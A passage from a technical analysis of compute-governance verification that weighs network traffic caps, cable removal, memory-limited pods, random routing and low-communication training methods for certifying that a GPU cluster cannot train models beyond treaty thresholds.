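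Speed should be less of an obstacle for a limiter than for devices that record traffic, because a limiter only has to count the data and hold back the excess. When Amodo Design tried to compute a digital fingerprint of every packet with a DPU, its hardware-accelerated method reached about 162 Gb/s on a 400 Gb/s link, because the data had to pass through the DPU's memory twice. DPUs may also become standard equipment, since NVIDIA builds one into the compute trays of its newer Vera Rubin racks and connects it to their network cards.

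The number of devices depends on where they are installed. A GB200 rack has 18 compute trays, so the example cluster would need 2,502 tray-level limiters. The accelerators in a rack communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, which doesn't go through the network cards, so limiters at the trays wouldn't slow inference inside the rack. Lucid Computing would put a single traffic shaper where each pod connects to the rest of the network, which would take 139 devices if every rack is a pod. Its design averages traffic over an interval, for example a minute. With a cap of 1 MB/s, a rack could send 60 MB at once and nothing for the rest of the minute, which makes serving images easier without allowing more data in total.

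**Removing cables** is the easiest measure to inspect. The operator disconnects the fast network between racks and leaves each rack one slow connection. Scher and Thiergart say plugging and unplugging cables would work, although it may not be a good long-term solution.

Disconnecting the cables between groups gives the limit a reversal time that a verifier can estimate. If each accelerator has its own network port, technicians would have to reconnect 10,008 cables. At two minutes per cable, a team of 20 would need about 17 hours, and much longer if the operator had also sold the cables and network switches. By contrast, anyone can flip Scher and Thiergart's two-position switch in seconds, so that limit depends on the cameras watching the switch. They recognise that countries can easily lift the limit once large training runs become safe, but can just as easily break the agreement.

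Removing the fast network doesn't make the remaining connection slow enough, however. Ordinary Ethernet carries at least 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, more than nine times what Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run needs. The most convincing arrangement for the example cluster is therefore to remove the fast network and put a sealed limiter on the one connection that each rack keeps.

The cap also leaves so little traffic that recording it becomes practical. Network taps copy traffic for later checks. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the links inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5% of the whole facility, even if they captured only random samples, compared with less than 0.01% for taps on its connections to the outside world. If each rack is capped at 1 MB/s, all 139 racks together could send out at most 12 TB a day, so a verifier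 could store all the traffic instead of sampling it.

### Choosing the number

Scher and Thiergart propose a cap of 1 megabit per second, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their alarm and hard limit at 1 megabyte per second, which is eight times as high. In their protocol, the verifier starts with a default cap between 1 and 10 megabits per second, and the operator can negotiate a higher one by showing that its inference needs it.

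The example cluster's operator would have good reason to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart's pod reads about 40,000 tokens per second. The newer estimate for a 72-GPU pod is 720,000, which is higher partly because chips and inference software have improved. At two bytes per token, each 72-GPU pod needs 1.44 MB/s, which exceeds both caps.

The table shows how different caps would affect one rack, for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and ten-second training steps. It assumes that the racks can compute and exchange data at the same time, and that exchanging data less often doesn't slow the model's learning.

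| | 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | 1 MB/s | 2 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of full text inference still possible | 9% | 69% | 100% |
| Slowdown if racks exchange every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | 107 | 13 | 7 |
| Slowdown if racks exchange every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | 21 | 3 | 1.3 |

None of these columns combines full inference with a hundredfold slowdown. Low-communication training and compression could together close almost all of the 100,000-fold gap between training and inference, leaving little room for a cap.

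Scher and Thiergart think compression could shrink the text to less than one bit per token. All of a rack's text would then fit into 90 KB/s, and even the strictest cap would not limit inference. But compression this strong probably requires a language model at each end of the connection, and ordinary file compression saves much less.

A more practical option, which Scher and Thiergart also recommend, is to set different caps for incoming and outgoing traffic. Every pod in a data-parallel run has to send and receive data, so the lower cap determines the slowdown. If nine out of ten tokens are in prompts, the answers from one rack need only 144 KB/s. With caps of 1.5 MB/s for incoming data and 144 KB/s for outgoing data, the run that exchanges every 100 steps would still take 93 times as long. A rack that generates long answers to short prompts would need a higher outgoing cap, which would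 weaken the protection.

The choice also affects whether the cluster could reach legal compute thresholds. In 8-bit arithmetic, the unrestricted example cluster could perform about 5.7×10^26 FLOP in a year. A 107-fold slowdown would reduce this to about 5×10^24, half the European threshold of 10^25. With a 13-fold slowdown, the cluster would pass that threshold in about three months.

A cap much stricter than this would gain little, because the operator could still train inside a single rack, where the cap has no effect. If the model fits in one rack, training there would take 139 times as long as on the whole cluster, however slow the rack's outside connection is. One rack would still perform about 4×10^24 FLOP in a year, four times the amount at which the draft treaty bans a training run.

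## Keeping each group of chips too small for the model

One way to stop an operator from training inside a single rack is to make pods big enough to serve the permitted models but too small to hold a larger model during training. The operator would then have to split every copy of the larger model across several pods and send traffic that normally stays inside a pod through the capped links.

### How much memory training takes

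A pod that serves a finished model mainly has to store its weights, which take one byte each at 8-bit precision. Training also needs room for the gradient and for the records of the optimiser, the part of the software that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how large each change should be. It normally keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights too, because many changes are too small to register in a 16-bit number. All of this together is the training state:

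| Item | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Lucid Computing uses a conventional total of 16 bytes per weight for training, and an aggressive total of 8 bytes for training with 8-bit numbers. It doesn't break down the 8 bytes, but they could consist of one byte each for the weight and the gradient, and two for each of the optimiser's three records. Training therefore takes 8 to 16 times as much memory per weight as serving, not counting the intermediate results that the software stores during each step.

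According to NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet, a GB200 rack has up to 13.5 TB of fast memory on its GPUs and 17 TB of slower memory on its CPUs. The GPU memory is enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, with about 7 TB left for the conversations in progress. But training takes 8 bytes per weight, so the GPU memory can hold the training state of a model with at most about 1.7 trillion weights, or 3.8 trillion if the operator also fills the slower memory.

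This protects only against models bigger than that. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, has a training state of 5 to 11 TB, which one rack can hold. A verifier worried about models of this size could ask for smaller pods, such as pods of eight GPUs. An eight-GPU pod could still serve DeepSeek-R1 but would be too small to train it, even with the pod's share of the slower memory. However, smaller pods would require splitting up the fast links inside each rack, which would probably make serving less efficient.

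### Lucid Computing's pods and router

Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design combines the memory limit with a traffic cap and a router. Each pod is one GB200 rack, sized to serve a model with 6 trillion weights. The forbidden model is ten times as large.

The cap is 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. This is 125 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, because Lucid Computing started from the heaviest traffic that legitimate use of a rack might produce. It estimates that a rack at full speed could process 450,000 tokens of prompts and generate 100,000 tokens of answers per second. The prompts would come to 5 or 6 MB/s, with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Requests full of images could reach 30 to 60 MB/s, and the cap allows at least twice that.

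The router sends each incoming request to a pod chosen at random from a group of at least 100, and pods have no other way to receive data. A pod's answer goes back to whoever sent the request. An operator trying to train across pods could therefore collect a pod's results on an outside computer but could not choose which pod receives them next.

For this to work, the operator has to limit every pod to answering requests. To search the web or run code, a model has to describe the action in its answer. Software outside the pod then carries out the action and sends the result back as a new request. Inspectors would have to check the machines for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones, and guard the machines with cameras, sealed enclosures and random visits.

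### Where the factor of 350 comes from

A model with 60 trillion weights has a training state of 480 TB at 8 bytes per weight and 960 TB at 16. At 13.5 TB per pod, a single copy needs 36 to 71 pods. If the slower memory is also counted, 16 pods are enough at 8 bytes per weight.

Some common training methods fail badly under the cap. In fully sharded training, pods split the weights and send them to one another as needed, so each pod would have to receive about 120 TB per step. That would take 11 days, while the computing would take about nine seconds. DiLoCo, in which copies of the model exchange updates rarely, helps less than usual because the heavy traffic is now within each copy.

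The operator's best option is pipeline parallelism, with one stage (a block of layers) in each pod. For this case Lucid Computing gives the formula

slowdown ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β).

- τ is the number of tokens per second that one pod's chips could train on without any limit. Lucid Computing uses 12,000. It assumes that the model uses 4 trillion of its weights for each token, at six FLOP per weight, and that a rack delivers 2.88×10^17 FLOP/s.
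- S is the number of stages, here 16. Each token's data crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back, when the software calculates the gradient, so 2(S − 1) is 30.
- b is the number of bytes per crossing. The assumed model represents a token by 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, or 32,768 bytes. With fourfold compression this falls to 8,192.
- f is the share of pods that hold the stage the data needs to reach. With 16 stages spread evenly, it is about 1/16, so the operator has to send everything about 16 times before it arrives at a suitable pod.
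- β is the cap, 125 million bytes per second.

These values give a slowdown of about 370, which Lucid Computing rounds down to "at least 350". Without compression, the slowdown is about 1,500. If the operator can use only the GPUs' own memory, the slowdown is about 2,000 with compression and 7,800 without.

Lucid Computing calls these figures floors because, when it was uncertain, it usually chose the assumption that favoured the operator. For example, it assumed that no machine ever fails and no pod ever waits for another.

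### The rating of the rack

The rack speed used in this calculation is twice as high as it should be. Delivering 2.88×10^17 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation requires a rated speed of 720 PFLOP/s, which is NVIDIA's 8-bit rating with sparsity. The right figure for ordinary training is the rating without sparsity, which is half that according to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet.

Rahman's figure for the rack implies slightly less than half, probably because it is 72 times the rating of the B200, a slightly slower chip that NVIDIA sells in eight-GPU servers.

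With the correct rating, τ falls to 6,000 tokens per second and the slowdown falls from 370 to about 185. The slowdown shrinks because the unrestricted run used for comparison takes twice as long as Lucid Computing assumed. The forbidden run still takes the example cluster about 280 years, because the network limits its speed under the cap.

This makes the cluster's output under the cap a safer basis for a certificate than the slowdown factor. Each rack could train on about 32 tokens per second, and all 139 racks together would contribute about 3.4×10^24 FLOP a year to training the 60-trillion-weight model, which is a third of the European threshold.

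The same error made Lucid Computing's cap too high. At the lower rating, a rack can read only half as many prompts, so a cap of 0.5 Gb/s would leave about as much headroom as before and bring the slowdown back to around 370.

### Changing the cap, the memory or the model

The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would reduce the slowdown from 185 to about 18. An operator who serves only text could accept a cap of 6 MB/s, which would increase the slowdown to nearly 3,900.

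Memory has a stronger effect. A pod with twice the memory can hold twice as much of the model, which halves the number of stages and doubles the chance that data reaches a suitable pod. The slowdown therefore falls to about a quarter of its previous value. NVIDIA says the GB300, its successor to the example rack, has 37 TB of fast memory in total, and the newer Vera Rubin rack has 75 TB. At the same chip speed, the slowdown would fall from 185 to about 120 on the GB300 and about 30 on the Vera Rubin. Undeclared solid-state drives would also help the operator, but less, because moving data to and from them takes time. Lucid Computing therefore wants the parties to declare and cap each pod's storage and to include it in inspections.

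The size of the forbidden model matters most. The following figures come from applying the formula to smaller models with the corrected rating, fourfold compression and a cap of 1 Gb/s. The calculations treat each model as using the same share of its weights per token and the same count of numbers, 16,384, to represent each token. Smaller models usually use fewer numbers per token, so their real slowdowns would be lower.

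| Weights | Training state at 8 bytes | Racks per copy | Slowdown | Possible FLOP per year, example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 trillion | 480 TB | 16 | 185 | 3.4×10^24 |
| 12 trillion | 96 TB | 4 | 37 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 6 trillion | 48 TB | 2 | 12 | 5.1×10^25 |
| 3.8 trillion | 30.4 TB | 1 | none from this formula | set by other limits |

The design is much less effective at preventing the training of a new model of today's frontier size than of one ten times as large. The example cluster could exceed the European threshold in about ten weeks when training a model with 6 trillion weights.

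### Ways around the router

Random routing accounts for a factor of 16 in the result, so an operator would try to get around it first. According to Lucid Computing's own analysis, an operator that decides which pods share a router can put pods with the same stage behind the same router. Every random choice is then a good one, so f rises to 1 and the slowdown falls to about 25 by Lucid Computing's figures, or 12 with the corrected rating.

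One proposed solution is for an auditor to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly, for example every week. After each reshuffle, the operator would have to reload up to 30 TB into every pod, which would take nearly 70 hours under the cap. That leaves about 100 hours of the week for training, so weekly reshuffles would raise the slowdown only from 25 to about 42. Reshuffling every two days would work much better, because the operator would never finish reloading. For the example cluster, a simpler solution is to put all 139 racks behind one router, so the operator has no groups to choose.

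The analysis omits another possible way around the router. It assumes that a pod receives a whole message before it can detect that the message was meant for a different stage. If the pod could break off the connection after the first few bytes, a wrong delivery would take almost no time and the slowdown would again fall to about 12. To prevent this, the router would have to collect each message in full and always deliver all of it.

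Lucid Computing also suggests letting an overloaded pod leave the pool for a few seconds, but acknowledges that this would need limits. If most pods could leave at once, the operator could make sure only those with the right stage were available. And because the cap applies to a one-minute average, each group of pods could receive its whole minute's allowance during its turn.

### Compression

Lucid Computing's figure of about 140 assumes eightfold compression of the data sent between stages and an unusually narrow model, one that represents each token with fewer numbers. With the corrected rating, the figure falls to 70, below the hundredfold slowdown that Lucid presents as secure in its appendix.

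Experiments on small models have already achieved far more than eightfold compression. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues restrict certain weights so that the layers' results vary in only a few directions, except for a component that the receiver can reconstruct. Each stage then sends about one number instead of a hundred, and the next stage rebuilds the full result exactly. They used this method to train a model with 8 billion weights across four regions of the world, and it learned about as well as it would have in a data centre. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public test by the same team's firm, Pluralis Research. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs on internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. For each unit of computing power, the machines processed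 63% as many tokens as a centralised run on H100s.

Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, reached 128-fold compression with a different method, adding small trainable layers that squeeze 4,096 numbers into 32 before sending and expand them on arrival. After training on 26 billion tokens, their model with 2 billion weights predicted text almost exactly as well as an uncompressed one. The comparison somewhat favours the compressed model, because they trained it with Muon, an optimiser they found learns faster than the AdamW they used for the uncompressed one.

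The models in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than the one in Lucid Computing's calculation, and nobody knows whether such strong compression would work at 60 trillion weights. A verifier can still calculate what it would mean:

| Operator's method, 60 trillion weights | Slowdown, Lucid Computing's rating | Slowdown, corrected rating | Possible FLOP per year, example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
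| Fourfold compression, random routing | 370 | 185 | 3.4×10^24 |
| Eightfold compression, narrow model, random routing | 140 | 70 | 9×10^24 |
| Fourfold compression, pods grouped by stage | 25 | 12 | 5×10^25 |
| 100-fold compression, random routing | 15 | 7 | 8.5×10^25 |
| 100-fold compression, pods grouped by stage | none | none | about 6×10^26 |

A factor of 350 is therefore hard to defend as a lower bound, and the last row shows that two weaknesses together could remove the protection. Lowering the cap would restore much of it. With a text-only cap of 6 MB/s and random routing intact, even 100-fold compression would leave a slowdown of about 150-fold.

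The AI-generated appendix is useful mainly because anyone can rerun the formula with better inputs. Lucid Computing sells verification technology, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it published the figure of 25 itself. It plans to build a prototype and let others attack it at a partner's cluster. That test should show whether the router works as intended, but it can't show how far compression will go.

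A prototype could also measure the burden on honest users, which may be considerable. Random routing usually sends each turn of a conversation to a different pod, which has to process the whole conversation again. This hardly matters for a chat of a few turns, but if an agent makes 100 tool calls that each add the same amount of text, the pods would process about 50 times as much prompt text as they would with a stored cache.

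### A memory threshold for small clusters

Regulators can also use memory to help decide which clusters must register. The thresholds governments and researchers have proposed are based only on computing speed, which Rahman argues leaves a gap. Fifty older A100 chips are just below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, but they have 4,000 GB of GPU memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s.

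Rahman proposes that a cluster should have to register if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, which puts the memory threshold at 1,280 GB. By Rahman's estimate, this would have three effects on someone training in secret across many small sites:

- The largest model that fits in one unregistered site would shrink from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion.
- The operator would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality.
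- A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

The estimates come from Rahman's simulator, which extrapolates far beyond published experiments. They also depend on how many bytes each weight takes up. Fitting 91 billion weights into 1,280 GB implies about 14 bytes per weight. At Lucid Computing's figure of 8 bytes, the same site could hold 160 billion weights.

Rahman rates the measure moderately effective against both governments and private groups, with a low burden on everyone else. It would make secret training more expensive without preventing it, and the extra sites would give inspectors and whistleblowers more to find.

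The memory threshold would matter mainly for older chips and others with a lot of memory for their speed. It makes no difference for GB200s, because six stay below both the memory and speed limits, while seven exceed both, with 1,302 GB of memory and the speed of nearly 18 H100s. A single rack of the example cluster has more than ten times the threshold amount of memory and would have to register under either rule.

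## Training methods that need little communication

How much a cap on traffic between racks slows training depends on how much of that traffic the training method needs. Ordinary data-parallel training needs a lot. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Several teams have nevertheless trained models with billions of weights over the internet by using methods that exchange far less data.

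### Training alone and averaging later

The oldest of these methods, local SGD, dates from 2019. Each group of chips starts from the same weights, takes H training steps on its own data, and then averages its weights with the other groups. This divides the traffic between groups by H.

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Sarbakysh and Moskvin used to test their alarm, adapted the idea to large language models in 2023. One round has four stages:

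1. Every group copies the shared model.
2. Each group trains its copy for H steps with an ordinary optimiser.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the shared ones. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, is as large as a single gradient but covers all H steps.
4. The groups average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that reducing traffic makes the average worse. Rahman illustrates the problem with two groups walking down parallel valleys separated by a hill. Both make progress, but the average of their positions may be on top of the hill.

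Later versions mostly aim to reduce the time groups spend waiting. In Streaming DiLoCo (2025), the groups exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training during the exchange, so the network adds no delay if each exchange finishes before the next one is due. The latest version, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), proceeds once enough groups have reported and gives more weight to those that processed more data. A run can therefore mix different chips and continue if it loses some of them.

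### The largest public runs

The table compares the main training runs done over the internet. The FLOP figures use the standard estimate of six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The last column shows how long the unrestricted example cluster would need for the same work in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
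| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP | 2 hours |
| Psyche Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | 9 hours |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 15 hours |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 FLOP | just over a minute |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 FLOP | 48 minutes |

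INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so they were training 82% of the time.

Covenant-72B is the most important of these runs for a certificate, because it used the most compute and ran on recent chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join. About 17 participants contributed at a time. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them with SparseLoCo, which splits the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per weight, which is the 146-fold compression the team reports. Participants keep a record of the changes they did not send and add most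 of it to their next update, so little information is permanently lost.

The compression is 73-fold compared with the 16-bit gradients in the earlier calculations for traffic caps. Together with the 30 steps between exchanges, it reduces traffic by a factor of about 2,200. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a factor of 10,000 when they proposed their cap of one megabit per second, so the largest public run has achieved about a fifth of that factor.

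Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, with machines limited to sending 110 Mb/s and receiving 500 Mb/s. These numbers are hard to reconcile. An update compressed in this way is about 2 GB, which takes 145 seconds to send at 110 Mb/s. Each machine also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, which takes up to ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The numbers would nearly fit if the limits applied to each GPU rather than to each machine of eight GPUs. If the limits did apply to each machine, communication would have made the run take about 1.6 times as long, instead of the reported 1.06 times, though both factors are small for the purpose of a certificate.

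The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse on some other tests. But Llama 2 is from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues think differences in the training data explain most of the gaps, so the comparison rules out only a large loss of quality. Avraham and colleagues did compare Pluralis-8B with a centralised reference run and got similar results, but at about an eighth of Covenant's size.

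Orion-100B has the most weights but was barely trained. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes how the company Macrocosmos split each copy of the model across 16 single GPUs in different places. The run averaged about 65% of data-centre speed while training, and the company stopped it after two days to save money. At its rate of 9,000 tokens per second, training on the usual 20 tokens per weight would have taken seven years. The GPUs had a median upload speed of 856 Mb/s, so the run provides little evidence about training under a tight bandwidth cap.

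All these teams worked under harder conditions than the operator of a capped cluster would face. Machines joined Pluralis-8B 669 times and left it 607 times. The example cluster has identical racks, one owner and short cables, so its operator should do at least as well with the same bandwidth per chip.

### Rahman's simulator

No one has publicly trained a frontier model with these methods, so estimates at that scale come from models of the process. The most detailed is the simulator that Rahman published in May 2026. It starts from the operations the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency η to get the amount of ordinary, centralised training that would have the same effect:

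C_local = C_throughput × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

- η_H is the loss from exchanging rarely, 1 − α log10(H). For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps costs around 9%.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing updates. The simulator sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many copies that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is usually the largest loss.
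- η_act applies only if several nodes have to share one copy of the model, and covers the damage from compressing the data they pass to each other.

A further factor, χ, accounts for models that are too small for the amount of training they get. A developer with limited memory may have to keep training a small model well past the point where a larger one would have learned more from the same compute.

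Rahman applies this to nodes that each have the computing power of at most 16 H100s, running for 740 days. The simulator generously assumes that the developer has as much good training data as it needs and that all nodes finish each round together. Network latency hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to arrive.

The table gives the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP of centralised-equivalent training at different connection speeds. Costs cover hardware only. The slowdown factor follows from the number of nodes, assuming 40% utilisation.

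| Bandwidth per node | Nodes | Hardware cost | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million | 1.2 |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $18.6 million | 1.9 |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million | 2.7 |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million | 6.7 |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | about 250 |

As bandwidth falls to 30 Mb/s, the main effects are less frequent exchanges, more nodes and more drift. At 10 Mb/s, the cheapest solution instead has pairs of nodes share each copy of a larger model, and the chips wait for the network about 99% of the time. That 99% probably reflects the limits of the methods in the simulator more than a limit set by the network. Rahman says DiLoCo remains workable at lower speeds with stronger compression and more steps between exchanges.

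Cost also rises faster than compute. At 100 Mb/s, 10^24 FLOP costs $1.6 million and 10^26 FLOP costs $3.8 billion, which is 124 times the price of 10^25 FLOP.

The figure of 10^25 includes only useful work. In the 100 Mb/s case the chips perform about 2.7×10^25 operations. The European threshold applies to all compute used in training, however efficiently it is used, so the developer would cross it a little over a third of the way through the run. The finished model would be only as good as one trained centrally with 6.4×10^24 FLOP and sized to suit that compute, because the 160 billion weights that fit in a node are too few for so much training.

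To get these numbers, Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The 100 Mb/s case requires less extrapolation than most, with 34 copies of a model about twice the size of Covenant-72B. Simulated runs of 10^26 FLOP are far beyond any experiment, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above that scale. The one large correction so far favoured the developer, because the simulator had assumed 16-fold compression and Covenant-72B achieved nine times that.

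### The same cap with two very different results

Rahman estimates that a 100 Mb/s connection makes training less than three times as expensive. Lucid Computing allows each rack ten times as much bandwidth and still expects training to slow by a factor of at least 350. With the correct rating for the rack, the factor is about 185. The estimates are so far apart that one of them might seem to be badly wrong.

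The difference in bandwidth disappears once it is divided by the number of chips. Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s serves 72 GPUs, which is 14 Mb/s for each. Rahman's 100 Mb/s serves 16 chips, which is 6 Mb/s for each, but a GB200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100-class chips in those nodes. Per H100-equivalent the two caps are almost identical, and Covenant-72B may have run under a third cap of the same size:

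| | Cap | Per H100-equivalent | Groups needed to hold one copy | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing, corrected | 1 Gb/s per 72 GB200s | 6.1 Mb/s | 16 | 185 |
| Rahman, 10^25 FLOP | 100 Mb/s per 16 GH200s | 6.3 Mb/s | 1 | 2.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 110 Mb/s upload per 8 B200s | 6 Mb/s (48 if the limit was per GPU) | 1 | 1.06 to 1.6 |

The estimates differ depending on whether a group of chips can hold a whole copy of the model during training. If it can, the group can work alone for many steps and needs the network only occasionally. Lucid Computing's forbidden model has 60 trillion weights and needs 16 racks for each copy, so data has to cross the capped links for every token, and DiLoCo doesn't reduce that traffic.

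Both estimates can therefore be roughly right. In the example cluster, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits in one rack. Compressed as in Covenant-72B, its update is about 18 GB, which takes two and a half minutes to send under Lucid Computing's cap and as long again to receive. The racks would exchange updates once every thirty steps, which take five minutes at ten seconds each. Traffic would therefore at most double the length of the run, and would add almost nothing if the racks kept training during the exchange. The random router would do little to prevent this, since every rack needs the same update and it matters much less which one receives a message.

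This calculation assumes that a server outside the racks averages the updates and compresses the result again. If each rack instead downloaded the updates of all 138 others, as the participants in Covenant-72B did on a smaller scale, every exchange would take more than five hours.

Drift between the copies reduces efficiency further. For 101 nodes, the simulator estimates a total efficiency loss of about a factor of four. The example cluster would then be slowed by a factor of four to eight. In 16-bit arithmetic, it could contribute the equivalent of roughly 4 to 7×10^25 FLOP a year to a model of this size, which is well over the European threshold.

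Much lower caps would still slow the training of models that fit. With exchanges every 30 steps and the same compression, a cap of 1 MB/s per rack would slow the run about 60-fold and a cap of 1 Mb/s about 490-fold, even before accounting for drift. With exchanges every 500 steps, the slowdowns would be about 4-fold and 29-fold. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how rarely the racks can exchange updates before the model suffers, and the developers disagree about this. Cruz regards DiLoCo as stable up to 500 steps, while Lidin and colleagues say that exchanging every 100 steps already reduces performance. A verifier should plan for 500, since the operator would be the first to know if it works.

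Rahman advises against bandwidth caps for undeclared sites on the public internet, because a cap would have to slow down everyone's connection. That reason doesn't apply to a certified cluster, because at a declared site the cap affects only the racks that the operator has agreed to restrict.

### One rack on its own

A cap on communication between racks cannot stop training that runs within a single rack. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one rack of the example cluster delivers 6.5×10^16 FLOP per second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty bans training, in about 179 days, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers. It could repeat the Covenant-72B training run in 86 days without a network connection to other racks.

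A single rack could perform at most 4×10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic over 740 days, or 8×10^24 in 8-bit. An operator could therefore truthfully say that no isolated rack will take a new model past the European threshold in that time. Staying under the treaty's threshold would require smaller pods. Eight GB200s working alone would perform 9×10^23 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic over the same period, just under the limit.

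Such a claim applies to each rack separately, but the cluster's 139 racks could train 139 different models side by side, each using more than 10^24 FLOP within six months. Whether these models would be more dangerous than just one of them depends on whether a developer can combine them, for example by training one model on the outputs of the rest. Lucid Computing says that no published method of combining models matches the quality of a single large training run, but recommends that verifiers keep watching for one.

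The same 179 days on one rack would also take an existing model from 9×10^24 FLOP to the European threshold.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The slowdowns calculated so far are for pretraining. Rahman chose pretraining as the hardest case for a developer with slow connections and considers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also finds post-training particularly well suited to slow connections.

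Most of the computing in reinforcement learning usually goes into generating answers, which is ordinary inference. On the example cluster, one rack could do the training while the other 138 generate answers. Those 138 racks would send out only text, just as they do when they serve customers.

The one large transfer is the new weights, which the training rack has to pass on from time to time. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, this would take:

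| What the training rack sends | Size | At 1 Gb/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 8-bit | 671 GB | 89 minutes | 7.8 days |
| An update compressed as in Covenant-72B | 18 GB | 2.4 minutes | 5 hours |
| LoRA's additional weights, a thousandth of the total, 16-bit | 1.3 GB | 11 seconds | 22 minutes |

The racks that generate answers can work with slightly outdated weights, so they don't have to stop during the transfer. A cap of 1 Gb/s would hardly slow training. At 1 MB/s the operator would need compression or LoRA, and it isn't clear how much either would reduce quality. The public evidence is limited. A team post-trained one reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, in a decentralised way, but it seems to perform worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the decentralised method or a more general problem with reinforcement learning.

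The operator can also avoid the transfer by generating answers and training in the same rack, a case Lucid Computing's claims don't cover. One rack reaches the draft treaty's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in 18 days.

How much this matters depends on the share of a frontier model's compute that goes into post-training. If post-training took half of a developer's compute, a certificate that covered only pretraining would leave the other half uncertified. Developers rarely publish the split, and Rahman still describes pretraining as the phase that takes the most compute, without giving a percentage. Reinforcement learning has become common enough to be included in the industry's main training benchmark. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that the latest round has a reinforcement-learning test on Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights.

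For the same reason, the certificate has to state whether the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning counts as training compute. If it does, the example cluster could use nearly all its capacity for post-training under a cap that limits pretraining to a small fraction of that capacity. If it doesn't, the training compute total will look low no matter how much the model improves.

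Fine-tuning with LoRA needs even less equipment. The same benchmark includes a LoRA test on Llama 2 70B, for which Hardwareluxx compares results from systems with eight accelerators, a ninth of the number in one rack.

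## Chips built so that they cannot train large models

Caps on power or network traffic leave the chips as capable as before. A restriction inside the chip could also affect training within a single rack, which a cap on traffic outside the rack doesn't affect. Manufacturers could build such a restriction in several ways, some much harder to undo than others. Installing new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, can remove a rule written in the old version. If the manufacturer restricts the chip by leaving out memory or arithmetic circuits, adding them after the chip is finished is close to impossible.

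### Rules in firmware

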